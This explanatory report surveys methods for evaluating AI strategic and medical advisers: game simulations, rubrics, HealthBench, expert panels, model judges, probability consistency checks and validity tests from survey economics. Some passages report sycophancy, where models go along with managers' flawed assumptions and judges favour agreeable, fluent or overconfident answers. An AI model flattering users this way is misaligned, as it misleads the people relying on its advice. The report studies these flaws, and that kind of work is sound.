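Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in Freeciv and on ForecastBench, their institute's test of real forecasting. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv questions 30 turns ahead and only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. An index of general ability correlated at 0.48 with the Freeciv scores and, in a smaller group of models, at 0.68 with the ForecastBench scores. General ability alone would then produce a correlation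 of roughly 0.48 × 0.68 = 0.33, and the remainder is small enough to be chance.

Li and colleagues report higher correlations, between 0.79 and 0.95, with four sets of real forecasting scores, each covering only four to six models. They argue that their Freeciv benchmark measures forecasting in particular, because it correlates less well, at 0.76, with an index of general ability. But on three of the four sets, the general index predicted real forecasting better than the benchmark did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 compared with 0.86 to 0.95. The fourth comparison favoured the benchmark but included only three models. So far, a firm choosing an AI forecaster would learn at least as much from a general test as from Freeciv.

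Models do much better in the game when they know its rules, but nobody can give a firm an equivalent rulebook for its market. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 out of 100 on the overall index from Li and colleagues, and 51 when it had a manual on how the game works, software tools and more reasoning steps. The tools and extra steps account for some of that gain, but notes on the game's rules alone also helped another model predict the effects of changes.

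The researchers had to rewrite parts of Freeciv for their tests because, in the standard game, some personality traits had little effect on behaviour and wars rarely ended. They also tested the models in 250 worlds with different rules, maps and numbers of civilisations. Opus predicted quantities about as well there, while Gemma 4 31B did worse. This is some evidence that predictive skill can carry over to different rules, though only within one game engine.

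None of these studies shows that advisers who do well in simulations give better advice on real decisions. A convincing test would rank advisers of similar general ability in a simulation, then check whether the ranking predicts their results across many real decisions. Those decisions would have to be frequent and have quick results, like the bakery chain's, so the firm would still have to assume that the ranking also holds for a product launch.

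Adaptive opponents are even harder to simulate. The rival civilisations in Freeciv follow programmed rules and never study the adviser. A real competitor might ask the same AI model what the firm is likely to do and plan around the answer. Human players could do this in a simulation, but they would remember the previous run, so the researcher would need new players for each repetition.

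## Expert panels, rubrics and model judges

A firm that can't rerun its decision, even in a simulated market, can still ask an experienced strategist to read the advisor's memo and judge its reasoning. The strategist doesn't need sales figures and will judge the memo more fairly without them. But the firm is then using the strategist's opinion in place of a known correct answer, and has to decide how far to trust it.

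### What a good decision consists of

Decision analysts have lists of what a reviewer should look for. Ronald Howard taught that a decision rests on what people can do, what they know and what they want. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016) expand this to six elements in their book *Decision Quality*. For the product launch, a reviewer would ask about each of them:

- Frame: is timing the real question, or should the firm drop the product?
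- Alternatives: did the advisor consider a trial in one city?
- Information: where did the 70% and the 50% come from?
- Values: how much does the firm mind the risk of losing everything?
- Reasoning: does the recommendation follow from the other elements?
- Commitment: will the firm pay for another year of work?

Spetzler, Winter and Meyer compare the elements of a decision to links in a chain, because a decision is only as good as its weakest element. An element gets full marks when improving it further wouldn't be worth the extra effort or money. A manager choosing a printer can therefore decide well after ten minutes' research.

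A reviewer can assess most of these elements on the day the advisor delivers the memo. Some are easy to check, such as whether the memo mentions a trial in one city. Judging whether 70% was a reasonable estimate takes knowledge of the market, and two reviewers who have it may still disagree.

### From elements to marks

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to mark a response. The firm could write one for the launch memo:

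| Criterion | Element | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each option's chance of success and the evidence for it | Information | 10 |
| Considers a trial in one city | Alternatives | 8 |
| Says how much risk the firm is willing to take | Values | 7 |
| Shows how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the advice | Reasoning | 5 |
| Ignores the possibility that a rival will arrive | Information | −6 |

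A common way to calculate the score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points.

A memo that leaves out the trial and the rival but does everything else earns 10 + 7 + 5 − 6 = 16 of 30 points, or 53%. Breaking the review into small questions makes it more repeatable, because graders who disagree about the memo as a whole may still agree on whether it mentions a rival.

Adding up points conflicts with the idea that a decision is only as good as its weakest part. A memo that fails only the first criterion gets 20 of 30 points, or 67%, although its advice may rest on invented probabilities. The firm could set a minimum score for each criterion instead, but it would then have to decide which failures are fatal.

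The rubric also gives no points for the recommendation, so two memos with opposite advice could both score 100%. If the firm added ten points for recommending a wait, the rubric would treat waiting as the right answer, but the firm doesn't know whether it is.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used this kind of grading on advice from four language models about 30 management problems. The criteria included whether a manager could act on the advice, how well the model justified it and whether it kept to the stated constraints. Scores rose when people cleared up ambiguities in the request before the model answered, and adherence to constraints improved most. However, a plan can be practical, be well argued and meet the stated constraints, and still be the wrong plan.

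A rubric for the memo may also not cover what happens to it afterwards. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, which an AI system summarises accurately and a manager turns into a briefing. The executive who approves the plan may never see the assumptions and doubts in the original, even though nobody made an obvious mistake. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he reports no test of it. A firm could still apply the same rubric to the analyst's memo and the final briefing to see which points had disappeared.

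### HealthBench

The best-known rubrics for AI advice come from medicine. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians helped create its 5,000 realistic health conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, and wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the responses, such as accuracy, completeness and communication. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks each response against the criteria. Its verdicts matched those of physicians about as often as physicians matched one another.

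Each conversation has its own criteria, so the physician writing them can reward advice that suits that patient. One criterion might award points for telling a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, while another might deduct points for giving the same advice to a user with a mild headache.

A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

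One possible reason physicians do so badly on a test that physicians wrote is that responses earn points for covering every item on the rubric, while a busy doctor writes down what seems most important. OpenAI partly allows for this by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a response of 4,000 characters loses about six points. OpenAI also designed the test, ran its own models on it and used GPT-5.4 as the grader.

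Scores from different versions of HealthBench are not comparable. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study by researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin in which GPT-5.2 scored 88 on 500 HealthBench items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 scored 45.9 on HealthBench Professional.

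A HealthBench score therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions and grader produced it. The set-up can also change the score. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

An average score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them, suicidal crises for 4.5% and psychosis for 0.9%. Only about three conversations involved psychosis, so a model could handle it dangerously and its average score would barely fall.

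OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by other physicians. This is the company's own account, and it measures whether doctors approve of the advice. In the second Penda trial, experts also approved more often of the care clinicians gave with AI Consult, but the patients did not clearly do better.

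### Credit for agreeing with the panel

A rubric works best when the people writing it agree on what a good response contains. Medical schools also need to test students on cases where good doctors disagree, and some use the *script concordance test*, which tests how people interpret new information in an ambiguous situation (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008). Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a fact. The student marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how much the fact counts against or in favour of the proposal. A business version might describe a firm considering an immediate launch and add that a rival has just cut its price by a fifth.

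A panel of experts answers the questions first. *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students*, a study of trainee physical therapists, sets out the most common scoring rule:

credit = panellists who gave that answer / panellists who gave the most popular answer.

Suppose six of ten experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. A student gets 6/6 = 1 for answering −1, 3/6 = 0.5 for −2 and 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for 0. An ordinary answer key would give no credit for −2 or 0, even though four of the ten experts chose one of them.

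One objection is that the test rewards conformity. The ten experts would average (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) / 10 ≈ 0.77 on the question under this rule. A student who always guessed the most popular answer would get a perfect score and beat most of the panel. If the lone expert had noticed something that the others had missed, that expert's answer would be the best one but would score 0.17.

*Pain Management in Older Adults* used a panel of 13 geriatricians and acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not an external standard. In *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) note that researchers have proposed several scoring methods, which reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

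Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* that random answers on three published tests would score about two standard deviations below the average examinee. This result suggests that the tests can identify people who know nothing, but not that they can distinguish someone who reasons well from someone who is good at predicting what the panel will say.

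The physical therapy researchers discarded questions on which the panel split between −2 and +2, as well as those on which everyone agreed. A question that divides experts so sharply may be badly written, but it may also describe the kind of decision for which a hospital or firm most needs to know whose judgement to trust.

McCoy and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark for language models in 2025. According to *ER-Reason* (2025), leading models consistently did worse than expert clinicians on its 750 questions, which came from ten medical data sets. Developers have since replaced those models. The models may have misjudged how much the new facts mattered, or they may have given defensible answers that few panellists shared, and the scores don't show which.

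### How much experts disagree

A firm that relies on one reviewer may not realise how much depends on which reviewer it picked. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a way to find out, called a *noise audit*. Several professionals judge the same cases independently, and an analyst measures how far apart their judgements are, which can be done without knowing the right answers.

One of their audits took place at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and the company's underwriters each set a premium for them. To compare two underwriters, the analysts divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two:

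relative difference = |*a* − *b*| / [(*a* + *b*)/2].

The executives expected differences of about 10%. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, as when one sets a premium of $9,500 and another sets $16,700. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter was available. Among the adjusters who estimated the cost of claims, the median difference was 43%.

The audit proves that at least one of two underwriters who quote $9,500 and $16,700 is wrong, but it can't show which. It also can't detect an error that they all share. If the right premium for a case is known, the average squared error of the underwriters' judgements is

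average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where *bias* is the distance between their average judgement and the right one, and *noise* is the standard deviation of their judgements. The audit measures only the second term.

Averaging several independent reviewers' marks reduces noise but not the bias they share. Suppose reviewers' marks for the launch memo have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, and the whole profession's preference for caution leads it to mark a recommendation to wait eight points too high. The typical error of one reviewer is √(8² + 20²), or about 21.5 points. With four reviewers, the noise falls to 10 points and the typical error to 12.8. With a thousand, the typical error would still be about eight points.

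Averaging can also hide a disagreement about the rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners for the Thai bar marked the same essay 1, 7 and 8. The mark depended on a point that the marking regulations did not cover, and one examiner interpreted it differently from the other two. The average is 5.3, which none of them would have given. If a board received such marks for a strategy memo, it would learn more from asking the reviewer who gave the 1 to explain it than from the average.

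### Does approval predict success?

Experts could disagree widely and still be right on average. Checking this requires proposals that experts graded and someone then carried out.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) provide such a check in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, language-processing researchers had reviewed research ideas without knowing who wrote them, and rated those from a language model as more novel than those from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each received one of the model's or experts' ideas at random, spent over 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

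Once the ideas were put into practice, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The lead that the model's ideas had held as proposals disappeared, and the human ideas moved ahead on many measures.

The second set of scores is still opinion, although the reviewers could now see experimental results. An idea worth trying can also fail, so a lower score afterwards does not prove that the first reviewers misjudged that idea. But the ideas were randomly assigned to the people who carried them out, so bad luck should have affected both groups about equally. The larger fall for the model's ideas suggests that the first reviews systematically overrated them. Like the first reviewers, a firm reading a launch memo has to judge an idea before seeing its results.

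Expert graders can also reject work that looks competent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents did the engineering for a research project, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the results. The agents could evidently produce working artefacts, but the rejections suggest that they had more trouble with the judgements behind a research project. However, there were only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question may be reluctant to accept a different answer.

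Most studies of strategy compare models with experts without establishing who was right. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had language models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models, one generated by AI and the other entered in a competition. Single evaluations by the language models were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined evaluations across different language models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings tended to resemble those of the experts. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that a language model evaluated start-up plans at a level comparable to investors.

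These results suggest that a firm could replace some expert reviews with a combination of cheap model reviews and get similar answers. They do not show that either set of answers was correct. In the Kickstarter study, which did have outcomes, the best model's ranking correlated with the money raised at 0.74 and the best human forecaster's at 0.45. If their errors were unrelated, the two rankings would correlate at only 0.74 × 0.45 ≈ 0.33, so a test that graded models by their agreement with that forecaster would have given the best model a low score.

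### What sways a model judge

A *model judge* is a language model that grades the responses of people or of other models. It costs far less than a panel of experts and can mark thousands of memos overnight. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early study in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time. The paper also lists several known faults. When a judge compares two responses, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Judges tend to favor their own text, and perhaps any text that resembles it. A judge can also give the same verdict every time and still disagree with people.

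Some of these faults have simple remedies. The firm can show the judge each pair of memos in both orders, or have it mark each memo separately. The firm can also use a judge whose developer did not make the model that wrote the memo.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis. The penalty in HealthBench Professional is one approach. Another is to check afterwards whether marks rise with length, as *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, does. The correlation between its judge's marks and the length of the advice was below 0.10, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. A substitute judge from another family of models gave marks for the quality of the content that correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, although two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

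Confidence is harder to grade in advice than in most kinds of writing. An advisor who gives a delayed launch a 70% chance of success should sound unsure, because three in ten such launches will fail even if the estimate is right. Yet Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found that model judges marked answers down for phrases that expressed uncertainty. A firm that used such a judge to choose between advisors would favour those who hid their doubts. Asking advisors for numerical probabilities helps, because the firm can later score them against what happened.

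An advisor may tend to agree with the user, and a judge may prefer advice that does. Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave their four models instructions from managers that contained flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and the models that developers train to predict human preferences sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct one. If a director's request mentions that she hopes to launch in spring, the firm should probably remove that sentence before showing the request to a judge.

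### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each err in 10% of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong in 10%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that specialised grading models and language models often make the same errors. Three language models judged 84 cases in which a specialised grading model had confidently given an answer that differed from the reference label. Between 96% and 97% of their 252 verdicts matched the specialised model's answer, depending on the settings. The middle verdict of the three matched it in at least 82 of the 84 cases.

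The study treats these answers as errors because they contradict the labels, but when four systems all disagree with a label, the label may sometimes be wrong. Either way, a firm would have learned almost nothing by adding the three extra judges. A panel that includes people, or models trained very differently, is more likely to make errors that cancel out.

Developers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with human graders more closely than the graders agree with each other. *EuroExec* (2026), a test built on European executives' decision tasks, found this pattern with DeepSeek V4-Pro as the judge. But the judge rated the best models higher, and the worst models lower, than the human graders did. The researchers warn that this wider spread produced the stronger correlation and that the judge missed the subtlety of the human marks.

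A judge can agree with human graders more than they agree with each other just by being consistent. Suppose each person's marks combine an opinion that all the graders share with an equal amount of individual variation. Any two people's marks then correlate at 0.5. A judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would correlate with each person at √0.5, or about 0.71, even if that opinion were wrong.

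Choosing judges by their agreement with a panel can also eliminate minority views. Three model judges gave between 5.5 and 6 to the Thai essay that examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. Those marks are close to the panel's average, so the models would look like good judges, while a model that agreed with the examiner who gave a 1 would look like a bad one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* found that none of the more capable models took that examiner's view, and concluded that more capability alone would not restore it.

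### Fluent advice that nobody needed

At worst, a judge could prefer the adviser who makes the worst decisions. In the preprint *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (June 2026), Atkinson claims to have found such a judge. Several AI systems read the records of 800 Open University students and recommended what an adviser should do for each, such as arranging a tutor's call or doing nothing. Atkinson compared their recommendations with a reference rule and also had a model judge rate them.

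On day 56 of the course, the rule called for no action for about 70% of the students, but GPT-4o, working from a compact summary of each record, recommended some action for about 73%. The judge's scores showed little sign of this mismatch. Averaged over four dates, a system that searched a database matched the rule 56.3% of the time, and one that retrieved passages of text matched it 65.4% of the time. Yet the judge rated the database system higher, by 0.818 to 0.743.

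The evidence is preliminary, and some of the reported figures conflict. Atkinson says that the database system, which made the worst decisions, got the highest rating of any baseline. One set of ratings in the text supports this, but in the main results table the system beats only one of the other four that the judge rated. According to the same table, GPT-4o with the summary matched the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56. But if it recommended action for 73% of students and the rule did so for only 30%, they must have disagreed about at least 43%, so it can't have matched the rule for more than 57%.

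The reference is questionable too. Atkinson wrote the rule himself, and it uses students' final results, which no adviser could have known on day 56. Nobody tested whether following the rule would have helped the students. A tutor's call to someone who later passed counts as unnecessary, even if it would have spared that student weeks of worry. Atkinson works for a company that develops such systems, and he used only one kind of judge.

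One comparison in the preprint does not depend on the rule. Two systems used the same small model to choose an action, so they made identical recommendations and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. The judge rated one 0.849 and the other 0.918. That gap of 0.069 is almost as large as the 0.075 by which the judge preferred the database system.

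## Tests that need no outcome and no answer key

A judge's marks may depend on how an explanation reads rather than on whether the advice is good. The firm can avoid using judges by asking the advisor several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. The firm can run this *coherence test* without knowing which answers are right.

### Changing one number

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to launch a product at all. The advisor puts the chance of failure at 30%, and a success would earn $4 million. If a failure would lose $5 million, launching has an expected value of

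0.7 × $4 million − 0.3 × $5 million = $1.3 million.

The firm then asks again in a separate session, with the same evidence but a possible loss of $12 million. Launching is now worth 0.7 × $4 million − 0.3 × $12 million, or minus $0.8 million. An advisor who wants the highest expected value should recommend launching in the first case and oppose it in the second. The advice should change once the possible loss exceeds about $9.3 million.

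An advisor who recommends launching both times may have ignored the size of the loss, or may have lowered the estimated chance of failure. If the advisor now puts that chance at 15%, the launch is worth $1.6 million even with the larger loss, so the recommendation follows from the estimate. But a larger loss is no evidence that failure is less likely. To tell which happened, the firm should ask for the probability as well as the recommendation each time.

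The expected answers also depend on the firm's aims. A firm that could not survive losing $5 million might rightly refuse both launches, and one determined to enter the market might accept both. But any firm that prefers to lose less would be wrong to launch only when the loss is $12 million.

An advisor who sees both questions together can make the answers match, so the firm has to ask them separately. People may still remember their first answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. A language model is easier to test, because a new session normally starts with no memory of the last one.

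### Probabilities that have to add up

Forecasts have to obey the laws of probability, which gives a tester many more checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten. Four are shown below, each with invented answers that fail it.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Launch succeeds: 70%. Launch fails: 40% |
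| Consequence | An event can't be more likely than something it guarantees | Rival arrives by June: 30%. Rival arrives by December: 20% |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | Rival arrives: 50%. Launch fails if so: 60%. Both: 15% |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A is the weighted average of its chances with and without B | Success: 70%. Rival arrives: 50%. Success with a rival: 40%. Success without: 80% |

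To compare violations of different rules, the researchers asked how much money someone could make from each. Suppose the advisor in the first row treats 70% and 40% as fair prices. The advisor buys two tickets from the firm, paying 70 cents for one that pays $1 if the launch succeeds and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. The firm collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, so it makes 10 cents.

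The researchers' score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a particular kind of market that starts from the forecaster's probabilities. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its opposite, then

score = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the formula gives a higher score to the same gap when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

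Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o wrote logically related versions of these questions, and eight models from that period, with and without step-by-step reasoning, answered every question separately. Forecasters with fewer consistency violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as the conditional one, but other checks were poor indicators of accuracy.

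A forecaster who knows nothing can satisfy seven of the ten rules, including negation and expected evidence, by always answering 50%. That forecaster fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may help to explain why the conditional check was more informative. The correlations compare whole forecasters, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so they don't show that the more consistent of two equally capable advisors is the better forecaster.

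The researchers tested whether removing inconsistency would make forecasts more accurate. They built a forecaster that put several related questions to a model and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass particular checks might therefore make those checks useless as a sign of accuracy.

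The checks do let a developer score a model without waiting for the answers. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### Acting against one's own estimate

An advisor whose probabilities are consistent with each other may still ignore them when making a recommendation. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families for both faults that could explain a failure to flip in the launch example.

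They wrote 200 short cases from public data sets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. The model first estimated the chance that the student would drop out, five times, with no mention of costs. In a new session it saw the same facts along with the costs, and gave both a probability and a decision. Acting is the cheaper choice on average if

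probability of the event ≥ cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

Unnecessary support cost 100 and a missed dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out at 9% or more. The same formula explains why the decision changes in the launch example. A failed launch costs $5 million and passing up a success costs $4 million, so the firm should launch if the chance of success is at least 5/9, or 56%. If a failed launch costs $12 million instead, the threshold rises to 75%, and the advisor's estimate of 70% is no longer high enough.

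When the models gave only a probability and a decision, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Mentioning the costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers.

The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired the models' own original probabilities with the decisions those probabilities implied. Each problem had eight versions, which described the same costs as, for example, an insurance premium, a bet or a guaranteed payment. When the training examples also showed the calculation, contradictions fell below 2% for three of the larger models on types of wording used in training. The models coped well with new subjects but less well with new types of wording. On those, three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when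 they were prompted to reason step by step. They had apparently learned to handle certain descriptions rather than to weigh costs in general.

In half of another set of problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes the support would take. The right response was then to name any missing cost and make no decision. Untrained models correctly identified what, if anything, was missing in 11% to 43% of problems. Training on short answers raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A firm could test an advisor the same way by leaving out what a failed launch would cost.

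After learning to spot missing costs, the models still misapplied the costs when deciding in 12% to 27% of complete problems. Five of the six models did best when one version checked for missing costs and passed complete problems to a second version, which made the decision. Together, the two versions got everything right 88% to 99% of the time.

The training did not change any model's original beliefs, whether they were right or wrong. A model that gave the failing student a 5% chance of dropping out would learn to withhold support every time. Yamin and colleagues therefore say their measures certify coherence rather than accuracy. They also cite earlier evidence that the most capable models are already fairly coherent, so these error rates should not be applied to a leading model.

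### Helzner's sensitivity measure

A test with a right and a wrong answer treats all mistakes alike, but choosing an option that is slightly worse is less serious than choosing one that is much worse. Helzner proposes a graded measure. It uses *utility*, the value that the decision maker places on a result, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

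exp(*α* × expected utility of the option),

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The number *α* measures how closely choices follow expected utility. Suppose one option has an expected utility of 0.6 and the other 0.5. If *α* is 0, the decision maker picks at random. If *α* is 10, they choose the better option 73% of the time, and if it is 50, more than 99% of the time.

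An analyst who sees only the choices has to estimate the decision maker's beliefs and utilities along with *α*, and choices alone give little evidence about either. Suppose launching gives a result worth 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, while not launching gives a middling result worth *u*. The choice then depends only on *p* − *u*. An advisor who thinks success is 70% likely and values the middling result at 0.6 will make the same choices as one who thinks success is 50% likely and values the middling result at 0.4, so the analyst can't tell from the choices which beliefs and values the advisor holds.

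In simulations where Helzner knew the true values, his method recovered *α* well, and his 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 trials. The estimates of beliefs and utilities remained vague. Replacing 25 of 50 choices with gambles at stated odds narrowed the intervals for utilities by only about 0.8%, although such gambles should help to separate beliefs from utilities because the probabilities are given.

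He then tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to choose which insurance claim to investigate, and the other to choose between gambles on urns, some with partly unknown contents. He varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, to see whether higher settings lowered *α*.

GPT-4o's *α* fell as temperature rose on both tasks. On the gambles, it fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.02, GPT-4o would choose the better one about 90% of the time at the lowest temperature and 74% at the highest. Claude showed no clear trend on either task, but the experiment could easily have missed one. On the insurance task, it could reliably detect a fall in Claude's *α* only of 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25.

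Someone with a low *α* may be choosing carefully by another rule, such as avoiding the worst possible result. A high *α* shows only that the choices fit some set of beliefs and utilities. In these experiments, the statistical model could assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims or gambles, so an adviser with absurd beliefs could have scored well. Helzner does not use the measure to rank models by rationality, and supports comparing values of *α* only within the same task and set-up.

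### Tests from survey economics

Economists have spent decades judging answers they can't check. A cleaner river has no market price, so economists ask people whether they would vote for a clean-up at a given tax, then test whether the answers make sense. Alexander and Kling (2026) applied these tests to six language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

Their main test was *theoretical validity*, meaning that answers change in the direction theory predicts. They took the text of a published survey on water quality and told each model that it was advising a household of four. The model could reason freely but had to end with a vote for or against the policy. The researchers varied the improvement, the area, the household's income and the tax, which ran from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years. The models answered each question ten times, casting 16,200 votes in total.

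Failures are easier to interpret when the model acts as an adviser. A person who offers less for a larger clean-up may have found the question hard, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

Support should fall as the tax rises. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round of questions, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. At $3,000, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes.

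A larger area should also be worth at least as much as a smaller area inside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o broke this rule in five of eight comparisons. For one improvement, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied that a household earning $35,000 should pay up to $1,620 a year for its local rivers but only $919 for a region that included them. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison the researchers could score, although many passed by default because the tax went no higher than $3,000.

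The researchers also looked at *convergent validity*, which is whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree. When they asked Haiku for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. Yet it had voted for a $3,000 tax on a poorer household. The researchers always listed "No" before "Yes", so its votes might reflect a habit of choosing the last option, in which case they would still be useless as advice.

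The votes of Sonnet 5 and Terra implied values about four and six times the average in the original survey of people. This shows that two advisers can pass the same theoretical tests and still disagree widely about what to pay. It doesn't show that the models were wrong, because human answers are not an answer key. Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without weighing the policy.

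### The same strategy for every company

Strategic advice should also depend on who is asking. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested this with seven two-way choices in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026). The choices included whether to centralise or decentralise and whether to compete or collaborate, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. The researchers varied the type of company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the question.

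Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the study ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The models usually clustered around the same answer. According to Romasanta and colleagues, they mostly recommended standing out from competitors over selling a standard product cheaply, using technology to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term strategies over short-term ones. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one.

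The researchers had expected varied answers if the models were responding to each company's situation. They attribute the sameness to training on text in which words like "augmentation" sound progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. Their explanation is plausible, but repeating an answer is a mistake only if the new facts should have changed the answer. Suppose a long-term strategy is better for 80% of all companies and 60% of start-ups. An advisor who knows only that the client is a start-up should still recommend the long-term strategy, but with less confidence, which a forced choice between two options would not show.

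A stronger test would change a fact that clearly reverses the answer. For example, a firm that will go bankrupt unless it launches within six months doesn't have time for a long-term strategy. If an advisor recommends the same long-term strategy to that firm and to an otherwise identical firm with plenty of cash, the advice is wrong for at least one of them. The tester should also change facts that don't matter, such as the company's name, and check that the advice stays the same. Otherwise, an advisor could pass by varying its answers at random.

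Advice can also be reasonable for each company but bad for all of them together. If every company in a market follows the same advice about how to stand out, none of them will. Evaluators can't detect this if they test the advice on one client at a time.

### Coherent and wrong

An advisor can pass all of these tests and still give bad advice. Suppose the launch in the first example has a 60% chance of failure. An advisor who puts it at 30% will recommend launching when the loss is $5 million and oppose it when the loss is $12 million, as the test requires. But with a $5 million loss, the launch is worth 0.4 × $4 million − 0.6 × $5 million, or minus $1.4 million. More questions about the stakes would not reveal the error, because the answers all follow correctly from the same bad estimate.

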